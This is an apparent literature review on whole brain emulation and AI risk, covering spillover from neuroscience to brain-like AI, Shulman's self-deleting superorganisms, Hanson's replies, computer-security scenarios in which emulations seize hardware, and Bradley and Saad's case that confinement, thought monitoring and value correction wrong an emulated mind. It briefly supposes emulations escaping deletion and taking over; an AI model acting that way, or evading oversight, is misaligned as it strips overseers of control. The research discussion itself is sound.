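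The table favours emulation research because it assumes that the research delivers emulations first. Suppose that, without any special effort, the chance of coming first is 5% for emulation, 10% for brain-like AI and 85% for AI built from scratch, and that a large research programme changes these to 20%, 30% and 50%. On the table's middling view, with a 45% risk assigned to brain-like AI, the overall risk then rises from 31.4% to 34.1%, even though the safest outcome has become four times as likely. For the pessimist, who might put the risk from brain-like AI at 90%, total risk falls from 80.2% to 79.8%, which would hardly justify a research programme. These numbers are invented too, and others would give a different answer. But they show why supporters have to do more than prove that emulation is the safest of the three.

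### When Bostrom would have promoted it

Bostrom thought a strategy of promoting emulation would be most attractive to someone who:

- is very pessimistic about humans learning to control AI;
- isn't too worried about brain-like AI, a world of many competing powers, or the second transition;
- thinks that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

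Extra effort can change which technology comes first only if the race is fairly close, and that condition has become harder to meet since 2014. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts most of the value of early investment in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

The last condition arises because emulation can't arrive unexpectedly. An AI researcher might have a sudden breakthrough, but an emulation project needs scanning facilities, image-processing software and years of work on models of neurons. Bostrom was therefore confident in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Speeding up emulation would matter mainly if AI development turned out to be slow. This might suit someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but fears it will come before anybody knows how to control it. He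 thought the dates were too uncertain to give this argument much weight.

All of these conditions concern humanity's long-run future. Bostrom pointed out that people who care only about those now alive have a reason to hurry, because almost everyone alive will otherwise be dead within a century and advanced technology might save some of them. *Superintelligence 27* argues, however, that once society has a modest chance of greatly extending lives by some other means, the same people have a lot to lose from a catastrophe and should become cautious again.

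### Whether to give money to a simulated worm

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Applying the policy to neuroscience requires deciding which brain research is protective. This became a practical question on the forum LessWrong in May 2014, because OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the worm *C. elegans* cell by cell, had eleven hours left to raise money from the public.

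The forum discussion *OpenWorm and differential technological development* (2014) opens with a supporter who had pledged $250 because of a blog post by Robin Hanson. Hanson had divided emulation into computing power, brain scanning and cell modelling. If cell models come last, computers will already be powerful, and the first emulations could be fast and numerous almost at once. If cell models come early, the first emulations will run slowly on weak machines, giving society longer to adjust. On this argument, people should fund cell modelling, ideally at the expense of faster hardware. The supporter then remembered an earlier discussion on the forum and added a note that the case now looked less clear-cut.

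The worry was that emulation research would help people build brain-like AI. OpenWorm's coordinator replied that better cell models would also help doctors diagnose disease and repair tissue. He added that somebody would probably do this work anyway, and that if the public didn't pay for it, a private owner might, and might keep the results. OpenWorm published everything, and he preferred power to be widely distributed "as a bulwark against tyranny".

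Publishing results openly is a reasonable protection against a monopoly, but it does nothing to prevent spillover, because AI developers can download the results too. Whether publishing makes the world safer depends on which danger is greater, which the participants didn't settle.

One sceptic dismissed the fear as a film plot. He argued that cell simulation would improve gradually, and that starting earlier would make it more gradual still. He also argued that teaching a machine to recognise suffering would require a detailed understanding of suffering, which would have to come from neurobiology. The supporter answered that a gradual change can still end badly if it gives people an increasingly powerful weapon that they can't aim. He asked how long the world would last if everyone had a pistol that fired tactical nuclear weapons, sometimes in a random direction.

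The most useful comment for a donor came from someone who had no firm opinion about emulation. He was nervous about spillover, and thought that if the question was this hard, the money would do more good elsewhere. He also noted that a worm simulation was tiny next to the $3 billion the American government was spending on its BRAIN Initiative. His comments suggest that a small donor doesn't need to settle whether emulation research is good or bad.

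### Eth's J-curve, and the tool he would speed up

Eth defended the emulation route while accepting much of Bostrom's analysis. He imagined a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. He argued that as AI becomes more brain-like, it gets messier and so harder to align with any chosen set of values, but that if it becomes similar enough, it acquires human values such as compassion. The result is a J-shaped curve, with AI built from scratch at a middling height, brain-like AI at the bottom and emulation at the top. He derived the curve from these two arguments, without measuring anything.

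On the second transition, he argued that the arrival of emulations would be fairly mild. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so minor copying errors might not matter. The world already contained seven billion minds of human intelligence, and none had taken it over. In the terms used above, *e* is small. He then argued that *s* is well below *a*, since a team of clever, ethical emulations thinking at high speed would be the best possible group to build safe AI. If they failed, biological humans would have been even less likely to succeed. The emulations could also give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour than biological humans could in the same time.

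These two claims are in tension, because Eth assumes emulations are about as dangerous as ordinary people in the first transition but much faster and more capable in the second. He could reply that the first emulations would be slow and the later ones fast, but then much of the danger would come in between. He also saw a problem with choosing ethical people to emulate. If emulations become cheap labour, employers will copy whoever is most profitable, and in a more competitive economy firms might treat AI safety as optional.

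Eth supported faster emulation research only if it didn't raise the chance of brain-like AI coming first. He thought nanoscale neural probes, which are small enough to record activity in a living brain at the level of individual synapses, met this condition. A great deal of the brain's computation takes place within cells and can't be observed by examining dead tissue under a microscope, so Eth doubted that the scan-and-model approach of the 2008 roadmap could supply enough detail. An emulation would need the probes, but brain-like AI might not, because its developers could invent substitutes for whatever they didn't understand.

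The probes would also help brain-like AI, and Eth's answer to this depends on how close together the technologies would otherwise arrive. Suppose, to use made-up dates, that brain-like AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2062, with AI built from scratch arriving well before or well after both. If probes bring brain-like AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives in 2056, a year before brain-like AI instead of two years after it. The three-year gain is much less likely to move brain-like AI ahead of AI built from scratch, because those two arrival dates were far apart.

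The argument works with these dates. But if emulation would have come in 2070, the probes bring it forward only to 2064, still seven years after brain-like AI. If AI built from scratch would have come in 2058, the probes also cause brain-like AI to arrive before it. Eth's argument therefore depends on emulation following closely behind brain-like AI, and he offered little evidence for this beyond how much the two have in common. If AI built from scratch is many years ahead of both, the probes don't change which arrives first.

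Eth preferred speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones. Far fewer people work on the protective technologies, so each extra person makes more difference. Calls to slow down might also provoke a backlash, or persuade only the most careful researchers to leave.

### Harmful until it is finished

Bostrom had treated spillover as one consideration among several, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) treats it as decisive. Its author would welcome a true emulation, but thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to one would be "quite bad". He expects a research programme that makes any real progress to end up in that range.

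He reasons that researchers will learn about the brain piece by piece, because its parts differ in size, speed, rarity and depth below the skull, and a method that works well on some will fail on others. He considers it very unlikely that a project would produce no data for years while its engineers build a scanner, and then produce everything at once. Real scanning and modelling begin with expensive, noisy, incomplete results and improve from there, so for a long time researchers will be able to copy some brain functions but not a whole person.

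These partial brain emulations needn't talk or think. The author's examples include a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If one of them captures part of what makes brains capable, AI developers can put it into their own systems and train the other parts, which only need to work for the developers' purposes. A useful system is therefore much easier to build than a humane one, and so likely to come first.

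If he is right, emulation research does more and more harm as it advances and becomes good only when it is nearly complete. He compares it with AI safety research, where he thinks the researchers who worked publicly on the foundations of AI advanced the technology without learning how to make it safe, and those who avoided the foundations didn't learn how either.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from partial success to danger. An emulation needs thousands of components, and many would be worthless to an AI company. A perfect model of the circuits that control thirst, for example, wouldn't help anyone write software. The author thinks AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, which he attributes to how little neuroscience has achieved, so he doesn't rely on past cases. He argues instead that a complete emulation would be powerful, so some of what researchers learned just before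 completing it must have been powerful too. That is plausible for the findings as a whole, but it doesn't establish which ones would be dangerous or how early they would appear.

One commenter thought it hardly mattered if findings from emulation research leaked to AI companies, because the companies were having no trouble making their systems more capable. The commenter argued that the companies would build superintelligence anyway unless governments banned AI research, and that under a ban there would be nobody for the findings to leak to. The author had good replies to both points. People want an emulation because it could do something AI can't yet do, so a successful project must at some point have given a computer a new ability. A ban would be hardest to enforce against theoretical work that needs little computing power, and emulation research would be a respectable way to do that work.

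The same commenter doubted that a mouse emulation could ever become a dangerous AI, however long it ran. The author agreed that the emulated mouse itself was not his concern. He feared that someone else would take the model of its cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. If a mouse's cortex was not enough, a careful project would model a monkey's next. So working up through animals, which makes a project safer for its eventual human subject, also gives outsiders better and better models to start from.

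### Sealed laboratories and blind copying

The author finds the obvious remedy, secrecy, rather implausible because of the size of the job. A rich, well-guarded project would have to do all the work itself and publish nothing until it had an emulation. He expects a human emulation to be by far the most complex thing people have made, and to take many years. Staff would leave and take what they knew with them. Even a rumour that something had worked would help competitors, who would then know it was worth trying. A small group that stayed isolated would probably lack the people and ideas to finish.

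Another remedy is to copy the brain without understanding it. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a team could run the result without learning how thought works. If the copy failed, they could close the project and keep quiet. The author grants that this is coherent but says that no real project could work that way. Every practical proposal saves effort by leaving out detail, and researchers have to build and test partial models to know what to leave out. Even a team that did copy blindly would have invented a method that anyone could use to copy a small piece of cortex.

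He makes a similar reply to people who want to save work by modelling one neuron, or one small column of cortex, and repeating that model across the brain. A compact model that produces intelligence when repeated many times is just what an AI developer would want.

A project could also leave out plasticity, in case the dangerous knowledge concerns how the brain learns. The author agrees that this would make the research less dangerous, but he thinks a copy that stays accurate for only about a minute would be roughly as useful as the language models we already have.

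He allows for exceptions. If somebody else had worked out the brain's learning algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have few secrets left to give away, and it might be worth racing to finish. He mentions the company Flourish, which is looking for the brain's core algorithm, as a group that might bring this about. He also says that he isn't an expert in neuroscience, that he formed most of these opinions recently, and that he believes "a little bit" that connectomics might be an exception.

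### Byrnes on which parts of the brain to map

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, makes the case for that exception. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into parts that run large-scale learning algorithms, mainly the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, and parts that do other things, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in *Asterisk*, calls the hypothalamus and brainstem, with some help from neighbouring regions, the "steering subsystem". On this account, the cortex begins rather like an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or to speak, and the steering subsystem supplies the innate drives.

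Byrnes wants scientists to understand the steering subsystem first and the cortex second, preferably a long time later. If they do it the other way round, developers will have a learning algorithm capable of AGI but won't know how to make it care about anyone, because they won't know what produces compassion in people. He thinks neuroscience is currently going in the wrong order, with researchers who have a talent for algorithms studying the cortex and how it learns from reward signals rather than how the brain calculates those signals. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, because much the same structure repeats all over it.

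A connectome would help to correct this because it is far more informative about the hypothalamus and brainstem than about the cortex. The connections in an adult cortex are mostly the result of learning, so mapping them is like reading the trained parameters of a language model, which reveals only indirectly how the training worked. Scientists also already have a huge literature on the cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it from a mouse. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small, unusual circuits with different functions, and few researchers have traced them except where a disease gives them a reason. The circuits for hunger, for example, are well known because of obesity. Cheap maps would reveal many others. Ideally, these would be maps of human brains, because human social instincts may differ from those of chimpanzees.

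As with any connectome, the map alone wouldn't explain how the circuits work, and figuring that out is slow. In the comments on the 2026 post, Byrnes estimated that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups of neurons a year, out of a few thousand. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. He hopes maps will show researchers which groups to study first.

Eth's advice was nearly the opposite. Eth wanted to watch living synapses because static images don't reveal how they change. Byrnes considers static images safe partly for that reason. Probes that recorded synapses in the cortex as an animal learned would provide the information about learning that he hopes will come late. Which tool is better for safety therefore depends on the goal. Eth was trying to get an emulation finished before brain-like AI, and Byrnes doesn't expect emulation to come first.

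Byrnes thinks brain maps could make it less unlikely that emulation arrives before other AGI. In his view, anyone who understands the brain well enough to run a scan of it will already understand it well enough to build brain-like AI. But if complete human connectomes were already available by then, emulation might come at almost the same time. With very good secrecy and some luck, the world might have a few years with emulations and no other AGI. Byrnes also gives several reasons why emulation could still come years after brain-like AI. Computers might run the brain's algorithms in a form so unlike the biological one that a person's memories wouldn't translate cleanly. An AI developer can fill a gap with an artificial component, whereas an emulation team has to wait until the biological one is understood. Some memories might depend on molecules that the map leaves out, and an adult brain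 might cope badly without the body it learned to control. These are also reasons to doubt the close race that Eth's argument needs.

### Where Byrnes and his opponent part

Byrnes accepted the main conclusion of the 2026 post in his reply. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would weakly guess that the research was harmful. Both men think that a project explicitly aimed at emulating a human would produce dangerous knowledge before it succeeded.

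Byrnes objected to treating all such research alike. He would judge each project by what it will find out and what other people could do with that knowledge. He is much less worried than the post's author about crude copies, because a copy that reproduces only what someone already knows is no more alarming than a language model. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how people work out things that nobody knew before. He also doesn't fear that someone will stumble on this by blindly copying a brain, because today's fastest computers can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if they have to simulate every transistor, and a brain is much more complicated.

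The author answered that a map of the whole brain would include the cortex. Byrnes doubted that this would reveal much, because thousands of small studies have already examined how cortical circuits fit together, and a large project would be unlikely to measure anything new about them. This seems right about the map, but it is less reassuring about the organisations that make the map, because some of them also intend to turn it into an emulation. Byrnes says that Eon, a company he supports, is pursuing both the map and the emulation, and that he cares only about the map.

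They also disagreed about how far to trust arguments of this kind. Many people in AI safety have justified advancing AI a little in return for a large gain in safety, and both men think the results have been bad. The author compared the situation to a used-car lot where there is probably a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere. In his view, funders have often failed to tell which projects are worth the risk. Byrnes thought this was an overreaction, like ignoring every warning of disaster because earlier ones were false. He said that the weight given to the harm of advancing AI should be "high but not infinite", and that research on what goals to give an AI does unusually little of this harm because nobody needs it to build AGI. The author suspected that such research was safe to publish partly because it avoided the hard problem of how a mind's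 values hold up as the mind understands and changes itself.

This stems from a disagreement about delaying AGI. The author would put nearly all his effort into postponing it, and thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could do so considerably. He said he wouldn't shorten a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he admitted the example might be a caricature. Byrnes would also like a delay but doesn't expect a long one. He noted that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and doubted that the world would be stricter about theories of learning. So he wants to start slow projects now that might produce a rough human connectome by 2040 or 2050, for whoever is working on alignment then. The author suggested that if they continued, they should each write down some numbers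 to find out where they disagreed most, but they agreed to end the discussion there.

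## Papers on the dangers of emulations themselves

Emulations could be dangerous even if every copy were faithful and no findings leaked to AI companies. Anyone with the hardware could duplicate, delete or edit emulated people, and no society has had members like that. A few papers examine the possible consequences.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that the emulations that would do best in an open market are those that form a "superorganism", a group of related copies who are each willing to die if that serves the group.

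He assumes that emulations can do almost any human job, that copying them is cheap, and that nobody restrains competition. People then keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs. This raises the price of hardware and lowers wages until wages only just cover the hardware, after which a small advantage decides who survives. Suppose, with invented prices, that a typical emulation does a dollar's worth of work an hour on hardware that costs a dollar an hour. A rival lineage that does $1.20 worth can offer $1.10 for the same hardware, which is more than the typical emulation can pay to keep running.

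Superorganisms get their advantage from deleting members. People work much better at some times than at others, and get nothing done while asleep. A group could save one member at its best, make a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion.

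Some people alive today may hold views that would let them accept deletion as emulations. Someone who thinks they would live on in a copy made last night might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey didn't ask about dying while a sibling copy lives on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. A few such people would be enough for the argument, because their copies could fill the market.

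A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undo the ban. If economies double every few weeks, a country that permits superorganisms soon overtakes one that doesn't. It might also be more willing to go to war. He imagines a first strike that would wipe out the enemy, after which retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace using captured hardware.

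He then applies this to two dangers Bostrom had described: a takeover by emulations with bad values, and unlimited competition that gradually strips happiness and consciousness out of the future. Superorganisms make the takeover easier and the competition less likely. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person, replace each copy before its loyalties drifted, and assign a watcher to every resident. It could use the copies to protect a liberal constitution or run a permanent tyranny. Rival states could also enforce treaties using joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they took no secrets home.

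Competition might spoil people's values before anyone had set up such a system, so Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first emulations very carefully.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that shared values help people cooperate, but doubts that they help enough to be worth the effort on a large scale. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, and a single brain is more unified than a family. Keeping a huge system loyal would mean finding and correcting every divergence in values, and it isn't clear that a mind keeps its values in a separate place where anyone could check them.

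His best objection is about learning. If three copies of one engineer spend a year working on bridges, engines and software respectively, there may be no way to merge them back into one mind. The group must then either keep a single template and lose most of what the specialists learned, or keep all three and let them begin to diverge, which the single template was supposed to prevent.

Hanson also thinks contracts would mostly be enough to govern copies. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. Society would need property rights anyway to stop one lineage from robbing or enslaving another, and extending them to copies within a lineage would take little extra effort. He concedes that workers copied from the same heavily trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than other workers. He expects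 this to produce somewhat larger organisations than today's, but not one that runs the world.

The two agree on more than this exchange suggests. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, describes a plumber who becomes a thousand plumbers every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life with two hours' work a day. He also says that most of the new society might be trillions of copies of a few hundred people. So Hanson too expects emulations to accept deletion as routine and to form enormous families of copies, but he disputes how far the copies' loyalty would extend.

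Hanson seems right that Shulman hasn't shown that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilisation. Shulman lists the gains from shared values but says little about the costs, and Hanson lists costs without measuring them. But the danger doesn't require a group that large, because copies of one person who made up a tenth of an army could stage a coup.

### Emulations and their idle landlords

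Hanson expects human wages to fall below what a person needs to live on. He isn't very alarmed, because people who own land or shares would grow rich as the economy grew. In the 2012 talk, he responds to the worry that emulations would take this property by saying that workers today could kill retired people and take their savings, but don't. He argues that an attack on one group's property would threaten the laws everybody else relies on.

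A critique of Hanson at Econlib (2016) predicts that emulations would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Within a few of their own generations, the emulations would have a separate identity and separate social networks, conditions in which "plausibly genocidal" conflicts begin. At a thousandfold speed-up, a 25-year generation passes in about nine days. Workers support retired people partly because retirees are their parents and partly because most workers expect to retire one day. Emulations would have neither reason to stay generous to biological humans for long.

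The same critic says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political and technical bottlenecks. If so, Shulman's race between countries would also be slower, and regulators would have years rather than weeks to react.

### Which technology comes last

Donors to the simulated worm had already met Hanson's point that the order of computing power, scanning and cell modelling decides how sudden the change would be. A small model that Shulman published in November 2008, in a debate that followed Hanson's essay *Emulations Go Foom*, helps to explain why. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation software, *h* the hardware available to the project, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The research accumulates at the rate

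d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Better software lets the same machines run more researchers, who improve the software further. If every doubling of *s* also doubles *e*, research grows exponentially. Growth is slower than exponential if *e* rises more slowly than that, and faster than exponential if *e* rises more quickly.

Shulman concluded that a large hardware base would cause an intelligence explosion, but in his equation more hardware only speeds up growth and can't make growth that levels off explosive. With ten times as much hardware, the project goes through the same stages ten times faster, so a doubling that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. The difference may not matter much to anyone trying to respond, because if cell models are the last component to be developed, the hardware base (*h*) will already be large when the first emulation works.

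*Superintelligence 27* adds that plentiful hardware would make it harder to limit how much of it a new AI could get, and would improve the chances of small projects, which are less likely to care about safety.

Hanson replied that a project that makes emulations profitably has no special advantage in making cheaper ones, since rivals with money can invest too. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the leading project gets its emulated researchers at cost. Hanson answered that using them still costs the leader whatever others would have paid to rent them. Shulman thought the leader would gain more by keeping the design secret for a while and improving it, since selling the technology would end its monopoly. In the meantime, it could pay for hardware by selling its emulations' work online while keeping them on its own computers. He also expected governments to seize the technology if they found out.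 Hanson called emulation an ordinary cost-saving technology and warned that people who plan for war tend to end up in one. Shulman said he wasn't predicting war, and wanted treaties with inspections so that nobody had to trust the leader.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also conclude that the order of research matters. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slower and the effects would be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A larger starting population would presumably include emulations of more people, making it harder for copies of any one person to dominate.

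These two recommendations conflict. If many brains have been scanned before neuroscientists work out the models, computers keep improving in the meantime, and emulations arrive suddenly on fast machines. If computing power is the last obstacle, the change is gradual, but only a few emulations can run at first, no matter how many scans there are. A sudden arrival currently looks more likely, since Schons regards missing data about neurons as a bigger obstacle than computing power.

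### Whether anyone can keep a computer safe

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can enforce their rights over processing time, an emulation that wants more copies of itself has to buy or rent machines, so its numbers can grow only as fast as its income. They consider this scenario comparatively safe.

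In the other kind, processing time is easy to steal. An emulation could then multiply by breaking into other people's computers, and a government that stole a single skilled emulation could have thousands working for it as soon as it had captured the machines to run them. Eckersley and Sandberg expect this to destabilise relations between countries. One scenario in the paper is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to the forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*.

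Their advice about secrecy depends on whether the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If so, publishing the technology makes it safer, presumably because no single group gets a monopoly. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing may make things worse. They point to some arguments that the computers can be kept secure, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

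The recommendation relies heavily on a forecast about computer security, and it reverses if the forecast is wrong. Anyone worried about spillover would count the free software as a further drawback. A participant in the forum thread also argued that a highly capable AI built from scratch could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. If such AI comes first, the balance between attack and defence will depend mostly on what AI can do.

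### Improving minds by trial and selection

For the early period he describes, Hanson treats an emulation as an opaque box that people either use or leave alone. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told Horgan that engineers could build an emulation without understanding the whole, much as Sandberg and Bostrom had argued. Such engineers would have no idea how to redesign it to be cleverer.

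Some forum posts argue that people could improve emulations the way breeders improve cattle, without knowing why any particular change helped. They would make many copies, alter each one at random, test them all on hard problems, and start again from the best performers. Repeated often enough, this might produce an intelligence explosion that began with a human being.

The test measures only problem-solving, so it can miss changes in other traits. Suppose each round shifts some trait, such as concern for strangers, by one unit in a random direction. Many of the shifts cancel out, and after a hundred rounds the typical drift is about ten units, the square root of a hundred. But if the best performers also tend to be colder by half a unit a round, those shifts add up to fifty units. The numbers are invented, but steady pressure in one direction does far more damage than random shifts. Shulman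 describes how competition might create this pressure. If an alteration raises both output and the risk of insanity, firms that refuse to use it lose to firms that accept it.

Most random changes to a brain would make it worse, so the method would also create many damaged people. The volunteers would be those who didn't mind doing this to copies of themselves, and they may not be the people most inclined to worry about their values.

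Supporters of the idea suggest leaving long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that each improved generation has time to work out how to prevent further drift. They also suggest stopping after modest gains and having the slightly cleverer emulations design a safe AI. Finding out how clever a mind is requires giving it time to attempt difficult problems, so unmodified emulations running at the same speed could monitor the modified ones. But a competitor who skips the gaps gets ahead, so these safeguards need strict regulation or a monopoly, which is close to the opposite of what Eckersley and Sandberg recommend.

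Such a process could produce a superintelligence that keeps part of what people value, an outcome between success and extinction. It might also carry a slightly higher risk of something worse than extinction, because human brains are already capable of malice.

### How to make Emma safe

The remedies for all these dangers involve testing, watching, altering and deleting emulated people. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) explore what this would be like for the person through the story of Emma. A company called OpenMind creates her in the 2080s, decades after AI disasters led governments to ban further progress with ordinary AI.

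OpenMind builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers, averaging many settings across them. At first she is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and after another million or so she can think clearly. The company then spends ten million subjective years correcting her values and another ten billion testing copies of her in groups before releasing her for general use. The company finds that she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

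Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits. Seven of them follow fairly directly from safety measures.

| What OpenMind does | Why it helps with safety | The wrong to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Lets her think she has escaped | Reveals what she would do if free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts and behaviour | Exposes hidden plans | Surveillance |
| Removes unwanted beliefs and goals | Corrects her values | Brainwashing |
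| Puts her through betrayal and bereavement | Tests her values under stress | Suffering |
| Deletes unsatisfactory versions | Gets rid of unsafe minds | Destruction |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | Prevents escape | Confinement |
| Limits her ability to seek power or improve herself | Reduces what she could do if she turned hostile | Stunting |

The other three are that she is created for the company's purposes, that her labour is sold, and that she has no say in the rules she lives under. These concern commerce and politics more than safety.

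OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that the company could give her enough pleasure to make up for the rest. Bradley and Saad answer that companies probably wouldn't pay for this, just as most shoppers don't pay extra for meat from animals that lived well. A benefit also doesn't cancel a wrong, and pleasure for a later Emma doesn't help an earlier Emma whom the company deleted. OpenMind might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use as an excuse.

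Asking Emma to consent doesn't work either. Making her able to consent already does much of the harm, and people can't give informed consent while someone is systematically deceiving them.

They don't need to be sure that Emma is conscious. They think it is reasonable to give that at least a 50% chance, and unreasonable on current evidence to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1%, ten billion subjective years of testing equals, in expectation, a hundred million years of a person's life. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that aligning one ethically is impossible.

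This argument has a gap when applied to emulation, because Emma is an average of thousands of people whom OpenMind tunes until she works, so she inherits nobody's character. She is closer to the copies with trained parts that critics of emulation research worry about than to a faithful copy of one trustworthy person. A faithful copy would need far less correction. The person could also agree to the tests before the scan, as Hanson suggested for contracts, so developers wouldn't need consent from somebody who doesn't exist yet. But they would still want to check that the copying had worked, and would use much the same staged situations, monitoring, and deletion when something looks wrong. A volunteer who agreed to a week of this might no longer consent after a subjective century.

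Whether deletion wrongs anyone may depend on how much the copies differ. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running exactly the same life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or no more. If it's worth no more, deleting a perfect duplicate might destroy nothing of value. That wouldn't justify much of the deletion that Shulman or OpenMind discuss, since copies with different tasks and tests have different experiences from the first moment.

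### From virtual mice to people

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulated animals long before anyone emulates a person. Anders Sandberg expects them to begin with pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to vertebrates, according to Inverse. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he regards the moral status of these emulations as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the real animal. If an experiment would be too painful for a living mouse, researchers should hesitate to do it on an emulated one. Nobody can know whether the emulation feels anything, so he would rather be safe than sorry, as he put it in the talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015).

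He doesn't extend this worry to every simulation. In *Uploading the Mind*, he told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing on the way out, but that a complex enough one might deserve concern.

The rule weakens the appeal of virtual laboratory animals, which is that they would spare real ones. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also warned that building an accurate simulation will probably require experiments on living animals first.

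The rule also constrains the cautious route to human emulation, which goes through flies, mice and monkeys. A project that followed it would need as good a reason to frighten an emulated monkey as to frighten a real one, even if it could restore the emulation afterwards. The rule is hardest to apply to failed emulations, because no living animal corresponds to, for example, a mouse with working fear circuits and no ability to calm down. Early projects would produce many such failures, and early human projects would produce the human equivalent.

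Bradley and Saad argue that switching off the brain's pain centre in the software to prevent suffering would probably impair the mind in other ways, and that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. Chomanski (2022) treats the vulnerability of conscious emulations as mainly a problem of institutional design rather than individual conscience. That approach fits the problem better than relying on owners to be kind, because an emulation can't leave the computer that runs it.

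### Premises open to testing now

None of these papers predicts an event that should have happened by now. The closest Shulman comes to giving a date is saying that emulation might be feasible by the middle of the century, an estimate he takes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The papers mostly work out what would follow if emulations were cheap, easy to copy and in competition with one another, which nobody can observe yet.

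Some of the premises are easier to test. Shulman's productivity argument depends on a large gap between a person's best hour and their average one, and he cites studies of fatigue and lost sleep in support. Psychologists could measure that gap for different kinds of work, which would put a rough limit on the gain from saved copies. Historians could examine Hanson's claim that loyalty weakens with scale by studying armies and religious movements as well as firms. Computer break-ins each year provide evidence about whether owners can keep intruders out, but not yet about intruders that are emulations.

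Researchers could test the selection argument on a model of a fly's brain. They would alter many copies at random, select for success at one task over many generations, and record whether other behaviour changed too. The experiment would give some idea of how fast the rest of a brain drifts under selection for a single ability, though it couldn't show a loss of morals, since a fly has none.

Bradley and Saad's moral claims can't be tested this way. But their factual premise is already partly true, because developers use or expect to use confinement, surveillance and goal modification on ordinary AI, which is why Bradley and Saad included them in Emma's story. They also apply the argument to the near-term successors of today's language models, though it is much harder to say whether those systems can be wronged than whether Emma can.

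## Polls and workshops

People interested in emulation have held several polls and workshops, and the results seem to contradict each other. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from asking different questions. It is consistent to hope that emulation arrives before AGI, doubt that it will, and oppose spending money on it.

### The Singularity Summit workshops of 2009 and 2011

Salamon mentions an informal poll at a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI run by the Singularity Institute, where she worked. She reports that the "vast majority" of participants believed emulation would allow a safer route to AGI, but she doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question.

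One account, apparently of the same workshop, goes further and reports that everyone present wished emulation would come first. Its writer thought they wished this mostly out of fear that AI built from scratch would go from modest to overpowering almost overnight, not out of optimism about emulation. If that's right, the poll mainly measured participants' fear of AI built from scratch.

After the 2011 summit, the institute held a two-day workshop that seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Most of the institute's staff and a few outsiders spent more than ten hours on emulation, and Salamon and her colleague Luke Muehlhauser then wrote a short report. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation.

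They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if the main alternative, AI built from scratch, came first. They still turned against promoting emulation, because they thought that work on it would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner, and that an earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely, other things being equal.

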